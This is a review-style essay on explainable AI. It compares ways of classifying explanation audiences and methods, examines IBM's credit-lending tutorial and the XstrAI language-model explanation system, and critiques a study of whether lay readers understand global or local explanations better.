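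The doctor's medical knowledge is the same in every row, and none of the three schemes includes it. As a patient, she could follow a technical report on her own tumour that most patients could not. As an adviser to the company, she could recognise an absurd diagnosis without knowing how to train a network. Her expertise in machine learning, her expertise in medicine and her relation to the decision can vary independently.

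### Separating what people know from what they want

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) also use doctors and patients to criticise such schemes. Some schemes call both "consumers" of a model, although they know different amounts of medicine and probably need different explanations. Calling them "executors" is hardly more precise, because both make decisions informed by the model. Schemes based on roles also tend to assume that everyone in a role has the same knowledge and needs. They reserve detailed debugging tools for creators, for example, but an auditor who knows less about machine learning may want to examine single cases just as closely. People's needs also change as they get used to a system, even if they stay in the same role.

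Other schemes place people on a scale from novice to expert. Suresh and colleagues object that this treats knowledge as a single quantity and ignores what people have learned from experience. They cite interviews with medical practitioners who wanted an introduction to AI but who, having worked with other clinical technology, already understood that a model would make mistakes and could think of cases to test it on. People's goals don't follow such a scale either, since almost everyone involved wants to know whether to trust a model and whether it is biased.

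The replacement scheme describes people's knowledge separately from their goals. It divides knowledge into three types: formal, which people learn from sources such as textbooks; instrumental, which they learn by using tools; and personal, which comes from their own lives and values. Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the "milieu", which is the social and physical setting.

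| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics behind models | Familiarity with software toolkits and ready-made models | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings tend to work |
| Subject of the data | Theories of disease, or the law on a question | Practice with the field's own tools | Memories of similar events |
| Milieu | Theories about society, such as how lenders came to avoid Black neighbourhoods | Familiarity with other AI products, such as virtual assistants | Values, attitudes and experience of a culture |

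In lending, an applicant's local knowledge can affect how they interpret an explanation. Suppose a feature attribution gives a large weight to an applicant's postcode. A data scientist from another country may see a useful feature, while an applicant who grew up in that neighbourhood may see a stand-in for race.

Suresh and colleagues divide what people want into long-term goals, the shorter-term objectives that serve them, and immediate tasks. This division makes it easier to see that the same lay person can need both local and global explanations. Suppose an applicant's goal is fair treatment and the objective is to challenge a refusal. One task is to check whether the lender used the correct income, which requires a local explanation. Another is to find out whether the model ever penalises people for their age, which requires a global one.

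Suresh and colleagues tested the framework on 58 papers about interpretable systems or their users, and found that it could describe the people and needs in all of them. That shows the framework is flexible, but not that it leads to better explanations. It may also be too fine-grained for everyday design. Rating each of the nine kinds of knowledge as only high or low gives 2⁹ = 512 possible profiles, not counting differences in users' goals.

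Schemes with a few categories have therefore remained attractive. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, use four:

- developers, such as engineers, who know the technology well but not the subject
- operators, such as doctors and bankers, who know the subject well but not the technology
- validators, such as auditors, who have a medium knowledge of both
- subjects, such as patients and bank customers, who know little about either

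The scheme by Dhar and colleagues separates doctors from patients by expertise as well as by role. Each category has a fixed level of knowledge, so a doctor who becomes a patient is classed as knowing little about medicine, and so is someone who has managed their own diabetes for thirty years. Dhar and colleagues accept that people can belong to several categories and offer the scheme as guidance.

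They also connect audience with scope, saying that global methods are typically useful to developers and validators, who want to know how a model behaves in general, while local methods are better for operators and subjects, who are concerned with particular cases. But their table recommends both global and local methods for developers and validators. The only methods it recommends for operators or subjects are counterfactuals, which are local. Counterfactuals would not show a doctor who is deciding whether to use a diagnostic tool how it performs in general.

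### Three explanations for one bank

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, IBM researchers Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) present a free software toolkit with eight explanation methods and a series of questions for matching each person with a method. The questions include whether the person wants to understand the data or the model, whether they want to understand a single prediction or the whole model, and whether the model is simple enough to read directly.

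The AI Explainability 360 toolkit includes a credit tutorial based on 10,459 applications from US homeowners for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record has 23 features from the applicant's credit report, and the task is to predict whether the applicant will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

| Person | Scope | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Global | Two models that are simple enough to read | A pair of rules, or a weighted sum of 36 terms |
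| Loan officer | Local | ProtoDash | Five similar applicants with the same prediction |
| Applicant | Local | Contrastive Explanations Method | Small changes that would have reversed the decision |

The two rules use only a general risk score, where higher is better, and the number of satisfactory accounts, meaning past credit agreements on which the applicant paid on time. Together, they predict a bad risk if the score is 72 or lower, or if it is 73 to 75 and the applicant has no more than 17 satisfactory accounts. The rules classified 69.7% of the test cases correctly. The weighted sum classified 72.6% correctly, slightly more than the 72.2% for a small neural network that the tutorial uses for the loan officer and the applicant.

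The data scientist thus receives a global explanation of one model, while the others receive local explanations of a different one. An online demonstration reproduced by Arya and colleagues shows why this matters. A loan officer is considering an applicant called Robert, and ProtoDash finds three earlier applicants who resemble him. The similarity figures for these three are weights that ProtoDash assigns.

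| | Robert | James | Danielle | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Robert | | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Risk score | 78 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 33 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| Credit card and similar debt, % of limit | 21 | 17 | 16 | 85 |
| Months since last credit inquiry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome | | Defaulted | Defaulted | Defaulted |

The officer notices that lenders had inquired about all four applicants' credit within the past month, and decides to refuse Robert for now. But the tutorial's two rules classify Robert as a good risk because his score is above 75, and James, Danielle and Franklin as bad risks. A data scientist who relied on those rules would expect the bank to approve Robert. For a bank executive who wants an overall view of a complex model already in use, Arya and colleagues recommend a surrogate trained with the help of that model, which avoids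 explaining an unrelated model. The executive needs a global explanation despite not being an expert user.

The loan officer's explanation also has problems. ProtoDash searches only among applicants with the same prediction, so the officer sees no similar applicants whom the model considered good risks. Preece and colleagues had warned that explanations without such counterexamples can encourage confirmation bias. In the tutorial, the label "Bad" next to each similar applicant is the network's own prediction, not a record of whether the person paid. The network misclassified 26% of the applicants in the training data, so some of the people who seem to justify a refusal may have been reliable borrowers.

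In the tutorial, the network rejected applicant 1272. According to the Contrastive Explanations Method, the network would have approved this applicant if the risk score had been 81 instead of 65, the average age of the credit accounts 66 months instead of 52, and the number of satisfactory accounts 21 instead of 17.

The applicant would probably struggle to act on this advice. The risk score summarises other information, so telling the applicant to raise it by 16 points doesn't help much. Opening new accounts would lower the average age of the applicant's accounts. The altered profile also contains 21 satisfactory accounts out of a total of 19, an oddity also found in some real records in the data. The method has an optional component to keep such profiles realistic, but the tutorial doesn't use it. As the tutorial describes it, the method only looks for increases, so it could not suggest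 paying off credit card debt, which stood at 57% of the limit.

Arya and colleagues included another method that could give loan officers explanations in their own terms. It learns from past decisions and the reasons people gave for them, then predicts both a decision and a reason. Few datasets contain reasons, so to demonstrate the method on staff retention, the IBM researchers had to make up data on 10,000 employees and write 25 rules for why people might leave, such as uncompetitive pay.

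They write that, in practice, a data scientist will usually choose the explanation on behalf of the person who needs it. They matched methods to people by reasoning about their needs and did not test the explanations on loan officers and applicants. The toolkit therefore offers more variety but doesn't fully answer Miller and colleagues' complaint.

### Rewriting one explanation for three audiences

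*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Danese and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that starts with the same information for everyone and adapts how it is presented, whereas different people at IBM's imaginary bank receive different information. XstrAI takes the SHAP values for one medical prediction and uses language models to write an explanation for a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. All three explanations are local, so their scope does not vary with the audience.

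1. The system puts the prediction, the feature values and the SHAP values into a fixed record, along with a list of claims to avoid, such as claims about causes or treatment.
2. A language model plans the explanation for one audience, choosing the order, tone and level of detail.
3. A language model writes the text from the record and the plan.
4. Another model compares the text with the record and can send it back for revision up to twice.

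In one case, the reviewing model rejected a text for a patient that listed high blood pressure and gender as reasons for predicting a stroke, when both had made that prediction less likely.

Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 predictions of diabetes or stroke. They used a language model to check whether each text preserved the direction of every feature's effect and the features' order of importance. They also estimated how many years of US schooling a reader would need, and asked five people from each audience to rate six texts.

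| | Clinician | Data scientist | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on direction | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Agreement on order | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| Years of schooling needed | 17.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| Rating for understandability (out of 5) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Rating for trust (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The patients' texts were much less faithful to the SHAP values. This is partly because XstrAI deliberately leaves out numbers for patients, which may have made some directions hard to detect. But simplifying a text doesn't have to make it this much less accurate. When Musicco and colleagues told a language model to write for a patient, with no planning or review, the agreement on direction was 99%. One of the two models they tried also wrote easier texts, requiring 10.4 years of schooling.

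XstrAI is designed to change the order of features. It moves those that patients can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.6 places, and others, such as age, down by 0.3. Musicco and colleagues consider this a legitimate adaptation. However, a patient may conclude that weight influenced the prediction more than it did, or that losing weight would lower the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP value alone does not support the second conclusion.

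Three other language models judged the texts and always identified each text's intended audience. When they ranked the output of 14 systems and variants, XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients and third for data scientists, behind two simple prompts. Their judgements of the texts for clinicians often differed. A language model's ability to recognise the style of a text for patients is not evidence that patients will understand it.

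The ratings from people are more relevant, but they can't show whether adapting the text helped, because each participant read only XstrAI's texts for their own group. The "patients" were five people without medical or technical backgrounds. Participants also rated their own understanding, which nobody checked. A better experiment would give some lay readers the clinicians' version and then ask all the lay readers questions about the prediction.

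## Eleven reviews compared: where the classifications disagree

Different reviewers have classified the explanation method LIME as a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification or a feature importance method. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss such classifications, usually called taxonomies. Speith chose papers he considered representative rather than searching systematically. Many of the disagreements he found are only about terminology, but a few concern what a method does.

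### Four influential reviews

Much of the vocabulary goes back to a short workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In it, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanations, which concern what else people can learn from it. He found this division useful but "not absolute".

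Transparency, in his account, can mean any of three things:

- simulatability: a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time
- decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning
- algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning program, for example because they can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution

No family of models has all these properties automatically. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also noticed that a tree can be simulatable in one sense but not in another, because its total size may grow much faster than the length of a path. A full tree with 20 tests on every path has 1,048,576 leaves, too many for anyone to take in, but anyone can follow one applicant through 20 tests. The whole tree is a global explanation and the applicant's path is a local one, and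 neither needs a post hoc method.

He described four common approaches to post hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. He didn't claim that they exclude one another, and his illustrations overlap. Under local explanation, for instance, he discusses the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output.

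Adadi and Berrada wrote *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) to introduce researchers and practitioners to the whole field. Their review covers explanation methods, ways of measuring explanations, the psychology of explanation, and cooperation between people and machines. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of more than 50 surveys, Schwalbe and Finzel reported that Adadi and Berrada's review discusses 381 papers and rated it 1 out of 5 for detail on individual methods.

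In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) give scope a prominent place in their classification. They first separate models that are readable by design from post hoc methods, then divide the post hoc methods into dataset-level and prediction-level ones, which they equate with global and local.

"Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning" uses audience to judge explanations rather than to sort methods. Under its criteria, the model should be right about the data (predictive accuracy), and the explanation should be right about the model (descriptive accuracy) and give a particular audience insight into the problem (relevance). A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may all want different explanations of the same genetic model, but those explanations should be consistent with one another.

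One of their examples doesn't fit easily on either side of the distinction of scope. Researchers had predicted deaths from pneumonia using records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features each, and a model of the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *g* converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. Each *f*ⱼ is the contribution of one feature and can be plotted as a curve, while each *f*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of features and can be plotted as a heat map. The asthma term showed that the model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received such intensive care that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients low priority.

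The part for asthma applies to every patient, so it is global in the sense that it covers all inputs. But it describes only one of 46 features and cannot explain any prediction by itself. An explanation can therefore be incomplete because it covers only some of the inputs or only some of the model.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) is the longest of the four reviews and examines about 400 works. It defines an AI system as explainable if, for a given audience, the system produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. It lists domain experts, affected people, regulators, managers and developers as possible audiences. However, the review does not classify methods by audience. It separates transparent models from post hoc methods, then model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones, and finally divides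 the methods by technique.

### Where the list of techniques came from

The techniques closely resemble the approaches in the workshop paper of 2016.

| Lipton | Arrieta and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Text explanations | Text explanations |
| Visualisation | Visual explanations |
| Local explanations | Local explanations |
| Explanation by example | Explanations by example |
| | Explanations by simplification |
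| | Feature relevance explanations |

Arrieta and colleagues don't credit anyone for their list, but they almost certainly took Lipton's and added two entries. Their first four entries match his in order and almost in wording, and they cite him for the three levels of transparency. This would not be unusual, since Schwalbe and Finzel call his paper a base for many later surveys.

Lipton had listed these techniques as some common approaches, but Arrieta and colleagues later used most of them as branches of a large diagram that sorts the literature. Overlap matters more in the diagram than in a list of examples, because readers use the diagram to look up where a method belongs.

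They also changed the levels of transparency so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. Lipton had argued that people often have to choose between decomposability and algorithmic transparency. The training of linear models is well understood, but to compete with neural networks they often need heavily engineered features that mean little to a reader. Neural networks can use raw features that people recognise, but nobody can guarantee how their training will turn out. People would not face this choice if every decomposable model were also algorithmically transparent.

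### One method under every heading

The list of six techniques is faulty because it mixes different criteria. Text and visualisation are forms of presentation, "local" refers to scope, and examples, simplification and feature relevance describe what the explanation contains. Applying LIME to the lender's neural network and the refused applicant shows the problem.

| Heading | Question it answers | How LIME fits |
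|---|---|---|
| Text | What form does the explanation take? | A sentence such as "Your low income counted most against you" |
| Visual | What form does it take? | A bar chart of the coefficients |
| Local | How much does it cover? | This application and similar ones |
| Example | What does it contain? | Representative cases, if the lender also uses submodular pick |
| Simplification | What does it contain? | A linear model that imitates the network near this application |
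| Feature relevance | What does it contain? | A coefficient for each feature |

LIME fits all six. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledged some of this overlap when they wrote that LIME belongs under both simplification and local explanation. Their diagram puts SHAP under feature relevance, local and visual, which are three of the four headings for model-agnostic methods. It also puts LIME among methods that produce rules, although the text correctly describes LIME as building linear models.

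Another weakness is that the list has a heading for local explanations but none for global ones. A surrogate tree that imitates the whole network goes under simplification, next to LIME's surrogate for a single case. Someone looking for a global explanation therefore has to search several headings and work out each method's scope.

Speith criticises other reviews for similar lists. Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis, place local and visual explanations only on the model-agnostic branch of their diagrams. Gradients are a counterexample. They come from inside a neural network, but they explain one output, and for images people usually display them as heat maps.

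Reviewers can avoid all these problems by asking about scope, content and form separately. They can then record LIME as local in scope, a surrogate model and feature attribution in content, and a chart or a sentence in form, without having to choose one of these as its true category.

### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith sorts the eleven papers by how they build their taxonomies, and suggests who would benefit most from each approach.

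| Approach | What it sorts by | Typical categories | Papers | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | How the method gets information from the model | Changing the inputs slightly; using the model's structure; combining other explanations | 1 | People developing new methods |
| Result-based | What the method produces | Feature importance; surrogate models; examples | 1 | People choosing a method for an application |
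| Conceptual | Several independent properties | Ante hoc or post hoc; model-agnostic or model-specific; global or local | 5 | People who want a solid overview, including those working across disciplines |
| Mixed | A combination of the above | Simplification; feature relevance; visual; local | 4 | Newcomers |

Neither a functioning-based taxonomy, which sorts methods by how they work, nor a result-based one, which sorts them by what they produce, is enough by itself. Changing the inputs slightly can produce either a feature attribution or a surrogate model, so knowing how a method works isn't enough to know what its users will see. A surrogate can also come from examining the model's structure, so readers can't tell from the result alone whether a method needs access to the model's internals.

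Speith's recommendation for newcomers is the hardest to accept. He recommends mixed taxonomies to them because these combine the most important distinctions and the papers describe many methods. He later advises caution with such taxonomies because they present overlapping categories as separate, which he calls "highly misleading", and newcomers are the readers least likely to notice this. Schwalbe and Finzel suggest the review by Murdoch and colleagues, among others, for beginners, and recommend the one by Arrieta and colleagues to practitioners and researchers.

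Speith also thinks that people can often understand examples and feature importance without much background in machine learning, whereas surrogate models suit people with a solid background better. But LIME's surrogate is a short list of feature weights, so it is both a surrogate model and a form of feature importance. An applicant could also easily read the lender's tree if it were a surrogate for a neural network. A surrogate's size and the words used for its features probably matter more than the fact that it is a surrogate. Speith's view of what suits each audience is his own judgement, and he did not test any of the taxonomies on readers.

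### Different names and different boundaries

To show how much the reviews disagree, Speith looked up seven well-known methods in five of them. His findings for five of the methods in four of the reviews are below. A dash means he found no classification.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate |
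| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local | Example-based | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Use of the model's structure |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbation |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |

Perturbation means changing a model's inputs to see how its output changes. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, matters when a model recognises a class, such as zebras. A meta-explanation combines the results of other explanations.

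Most of the disagreement about LIME is about terminology, and all the labels are correct. "Simplification" and "surrogate model" are names for the same idea, though "simplification" is a poor choice because it could also mean simplifying the original model. "Feature importance" describes what the user of LIME receives.

Counterfactual explanations can be both "local" and "example-based", so reviews that label them differently do not necessarily disagree. The first label describes what is explained, and the second describes how. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the same person with an income of 30,000 would have got the loan. This explanation is local because it explains one decision, and example-based because it describes an imaginary applicant. Belle and Papantonis discuss counterfactuals in their section on simplification, which is harder to justify because finding a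 counterfactual does not require a simpler model.

The disagreement about DeepLIFT and integrated gradients is real. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by perturbation and integrated gradients does not, and Samek and Müller say the opposite. Both methods compare an input *x* with a baseline input *x*′, such as a completely black image. Integrated gradients gives feature *i* the attribution

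(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*.

For each feature, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For the model *x*₁ · *x*₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient for *x*₁ at the point (*t*, *t*) is *t*. Its average is ½ and *x*₁ changes by 1, so *x*₁ gets ½, as does *x*₂ by symmetry. DeepLIFT instead records how strongly each unit in the network responds to the input and to the baseline, and passes the differences back from the output to the features, layer by layer.

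Whether integrated gradients and DeepLIFT count as perturbation methods depends on the definition of perturbation. If it means running the model on many altered inputs, integrated gradients qualifies, because it evaluates the model at points along the line from a baseline to the input. DeepLIFT doesn't, because it needs only one comparison and relies mainly on the network's layers. If perturbation means measuring the effect of a sizeable change rather than a gradient, DeepLIFT qualifies and integrated gradients doesn't. Both definitions are reasonable, but they group the methods differently, so a list of synonyms wouldn't help a reader translate between them.

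This classification could mislead someone choosing a method. LIME also works by perturbation and needs only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas integrated gradients needs the model's gradients and DeepLIFT needs its layers. A lender that bought a model from another company and can't see inside it could use LIME but not the other two, yet it might expect any method labelled as perturbation to work.

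Sorting methods by form of presentation leads to similar difficulties. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) uses five formats: numbers, rules, text, pictures and mixtures of these. According to Speith, it classes SHAP as numerical and integrated gradients as visual. Yet both methods produce one number per feature. They are probably classed differently because researchers often apply integrated gradients to images, where the features are pixels and a heat map is the natural way to show the numbers. A bank could apply the same method to loan applications and present the results in a table.

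Reviewers also disagree about the basic terms. Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability, which they also call transparency, as a passive property of a model, and explainability as the active steps taken to clarify how the model works. Schwalbe and Finzel call a model interpretable if people can understand its purpose and explain its decisions globally or locally. A neural network with a good enough post hoc explanation could be interpretable by Schwalbe and Finzel's definition but not by Arrieta and colleagues'. Speith objects to the term "transparent" because a network whose weights are all public is transparent in the ordinary sense but still impossible to understand.

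### The distinction of scope and its exceptions

Despite these disagreements, Speith found that three distinctions recur across the papers: whether an explanation is ante hoc or post hoc, whether a post hoc method is model-agnostic or model-specific, and whether an explanation is global or local. Guidotti and colleagues had already made the last distinction, scope, the main division of their 2018 survey, so it has lasted better than most categories.

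However, he adds that the distinction is less strict than people usually claim. Most methods are either global or local, but some are both. Murdoch and colleagues make a similar point about the results. Dataset-level methods often reveal something about single predictions, and researchers can sometimes combine explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole dataset, as SHAP's developers did.

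The reviewers also draw the boundary between local and global in different places. For example, they would disagree about this statement on the lender's tree: "Among applicants with low debts and an income below 30,000, we approve those who have held the same job for at least five years." It covers many applicants but not all. Murdoch and colleagues would call it global, because their dataset-level category includes relationships that hold for a subpopulation. Arrieta and colleagues would call it local, because they define local explanations as covering simpler parts of the range of possible cases. Allen, Gan and Zheng would also call it local. In one of the eleven papers, Sokol and Flach add a "cohort" level between local and global, which would fit this statement exactly.

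Everyone uses the words "global" and "local", but the disagreement is about substance, and it affects any claim about what local methods can do or whom they suit. An applicant could use the statement to check whether the lender had treated similar people in the same way. If one researcher counts such statements as local and another does not, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether local explanations help people detect unfair treatment.

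Schwalbe and Finzel define global explanations as accounts of a model's logic as a whole, but illustrate them with the question "How was the conclusion derived?", which most people would take to be about one conclusion. It would be more reliable to state which inputs an explanation holds for, whether one application, all those within 1,000 of a certain income, one group, or everyone.

### Combining, listing or asking questions

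Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that starts with the three shared distinctions and adds separate dimensions for how a method works, what it produces and in what format, and the type of problem and data. A method can have several entries on the same dimension. LIME, for example, produces both a surrogate model and a measure of feature relevance.

The combined taxonomy removes the confusion between scope, form and content. It doesn't settle the disagreement about DeepLIFT, because it has separate categories for perturbation and the use of structure but doesn't define perturbation precisely enough to decide between them. It also gives counterfactual explanations yet another label. McDermid and colleagues had put them under examples, but Speith puts them under feature relevance because they show which features would have to change. However, "an income of 30,000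 would have secured the loan" doesn't measure how much income contributed to the refusal, which is what most people expect from feature relevance.

Speith also suggests a database of methods that people could search and sort, because a taxonomy is of limited use until someone has classified many methods with it. Sokol and Flach had already taken a step in this direction with their "explainability fact sheets", which describe a method by more than 30 properties. Speith objects that with so many properties, readers lose the overview that a taxonomy should provide, but he concedes that Sokol and Flach were trying to produce a comprehensive list of properties, not a taxonomy.

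His objection holds up to a point. For post hoc methods, his own taxonomy has two options for scope, two for whether a method is model-agnostic, four for how it works, three for what it produces and seven for the format. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 336 combinations, even if each method gets only one entry per dimension. Thirty yes-or-no properties would allow more than a billion. But readers only have to learn the individual options, of which there are 18 in these five dimensions and 60 in the thirty properties. Sixty is too many for a one-page diagram, but in a database the detail doesn't have to destroy the overview, because readers can select the three properties that matter to them and ignore the rest.

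Schwalbe and Finzel deliberately made their taxonomy detailed. They examined more than 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021, described over 50 of them, and merged their concepts into one taxonomy, which they used to classify more than 50 methods. They considered this necessary because each of the most detailed earlier collections contained properties that the others lacked. In their view, knowing whether a method is local and whether it is model-agnostic "only just scratches the surface" of what matters in practice. Their taxonomy could help a hospital write down its requirements, but a beginner would need something shorter first.

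The third remedy is a decision tree, which Speith based on the one in IBM's toolkit. Its first question might be whether the system already exists or still has to be built. Unlike IBM's tree, it could repeat a question on different branches, so the same method could appear for different purposes. Speith also suggests separate trees for people outside computer science and for fields where lives are at stake. With ten yes-or-no questions per user, a tree can distinguish 1,024 situations. This makes choosing a method efficient, but a user who follows one path learns very little about the rest of the field.

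*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Oliver Buchholz, 2023) proposes classifying explanations by their purpose. Buchholz observes that researchers disagree about what to explain, to whom, how and why. He treats an explanation method as a means whose suitability depends on the topic, the audience and the goal. For example, a rejected loan applicant who wants to be approved next year and one who suspects discrimination need different methods, although both are lay users asking about a refusal.

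Classifying methods by purpose is closer to the choice people face than classifying them by gradients and perturbations. It also needs the most evidence, because someone has to test whether each method serves its purpose. The matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed would hold the results of these tests, but until researchers fill it in, such a classification will consist largely of informed guesses.

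Recent publications still use scope. Dhar and colleagues relied on it in 2025, and the regional explanations of Herbinger and colleagues (2026) closely resemble the cohorts of Sokol and Flach. The boundary between global and local explanations has not become any clearer, as the disagreement over ICE plots shows.

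## What lay readers understand from global and from local explanations

Ras and colleagues expected lay users to ask mostly for local explanations, and this view is still common. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, repeats the claim that users often find local explanations more intuitive because they concern the users' own outcomes, and describes global explanations as useful for developers.

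Researchers can test this idea by asking people which explanation they prefer, asking how well they feel they understand the model, or scoring their answers to questions about it. These methods can give different results. A patient might like a short explanation and feel well informed by it, but be unable to say what the model would predict for anyone else.

### One rule or all of them

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, tested the opposite hypothesis, that people without medical or technical expertise understand a model better from a global explanation. Their models were decision trees that predict whether someone will develop coronary heart disease within ten years. They illustrate the two kinds of text with a patient called Mr Bender. The local one amounts to this:

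- Mr Bender is at high risk because his weight is not in the healthy range and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even though he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high.

The global one lists every route to a high-risk prediction:

- A patient is at high risk if (1) they smoke heavily; or (2) their cholesterol is high, even if they don't smoke heavily; or (3) their HDL cholesterol is high, even if they don't smoke heavily, their cholesterol is not high and their weight is healthy; or (4) their weight is unhealthy and they drink more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even if they don't smoke heavily and their cholesterol is not high. Mr Bender is at high risk because rule 4 applies to him.

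The global text therefore includes the local explanation, so the experiment compared a local explanation with the same explanation plus the rest of the model. A reader who finds four rules too many can skip to the last sentence and look up rule 4.

Sivaprasad and colleagues recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of all but one, who had rushed. Each participant read five explanations, each about a different patient. One was a list of the features with positive SHAP values, and the other four were an easy and a hard version of each kind of text. The hard versions came from larger trees, with nine or ten leaves instead of six, and contained facts that readers might not expect, such as a healthy weight in a rule for high risk.

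Before reading each explanation, participants ticked which of 11 features they thought would influence the prediction. Afterwards they ticked the features again and rated the explanation. The researchers calculated two scores from the ticks:

- Change in mental model is the share of the 11 features on which a person's ticks before and after differ. Someone who first ticks smoking, cholesterol and age, and then only weight and alcohol, has changed their mind about five features and scores 5/11, or 0.45. The score doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.
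- Error in understanding is the share of the 11 features on which the later ticks differ from an answer key.

The averages below are all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | SHAP list | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps me completely understand" this prediction | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| I understand how the model would treat another patient | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
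| Too long and wordy | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Change in mental model | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Error in understanding | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Participants found the global texts much wordier than the local ones, but rated their own understanding about the same for both. The *p*-values for these ratings were 0.42 and 0.44, where *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Participants made significantly more errors after global texts than after local ones, and after hard texts than after easy ones.

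The second row of the table is the most surprising. People who had read a local text felt almost as able to say how the model would treat another patient as people who had read all the rules for high risk. Yet nobody could work out from Mr Bender's local text what the tree would predict for a heavy smoker. Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't ask participants to make such a prediction, so we don't know how often they would have been wrong.

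### Did most people prefer the global texts?

Sivaprasad and colleagues report that a majority of participants preferred global explanations, although the averages were nearly equal. The majority comes from a clustering algorithm, which they used to sort participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. One group of 11 strongly preferred local texts, another of 16 strongly preferred global ones, and the largest, of 22, rated global texts highest, but only slightly. The last two groups make up 38 of the 49 participants, or 78%.

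That figure is weak evidence of a majority preference. An algorithm that groups people by their ratings will produce groups with different ratings even when most of the variation is noise, and the 22 people in the middle had no strong preference. Participants also never chose between the two texts. They were counted as preferring the kind they rated higher for understanding, so the ratings don't show whether people liked a text or only felt they understood it. Still, if nearly all lay people preferred local explanations, it would be surprising for 16 of 49 to favour the longer texts so clearly.

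The higher error for global texts is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the two kinds of text were scored differently. After either kind, readers were asked which features had influenced the prediction for a particular patient. The correct answer after a local text was the features on that patient's path through the tree, but after a global text it was all the features in the tree.

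Suppose a reader ticks only weight and alcohol, the two facts that count against Mr Bender. If the reader has read the local text, this sensible answer misses smoking and cholesterol, so the error is 2/11, or 0.18. If the reader has read the global text, it also misses HDL cholesterol, so the error is 3/11, or 0.27.

The counts of individual mistakes suggest that this mattered. After the hard global text, participants made 161 mistakes, and in 139 of them they failed to tick a feature in the key. Of the 49 participants, 35 left out triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Some had probably misread the text. Sivaprasad and colleagues blame the similar names of the cholesterol measurements and the "even if" phrases, which led about half the readers or more to leave out the feature concerned. Other participants may have answered the question about the patient.

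The key can't explain all of the extra confusion, though. Participants also ticked features that were not in the text at all, 22 times after the hard global text and 7 times after the hard local one.

There are other reasons for caution. The local and global texts described different trees, built from records of different age groups and sexes, so some trees may have been easier to explain than others. All participants saw the SHAP list first, when the task was new. 82% of them were between 18 and 30 and had little reason to worry about their own hearts. A patient who has just received a high-risk result might read four rules much more carefully, or might stop reading at the first one.

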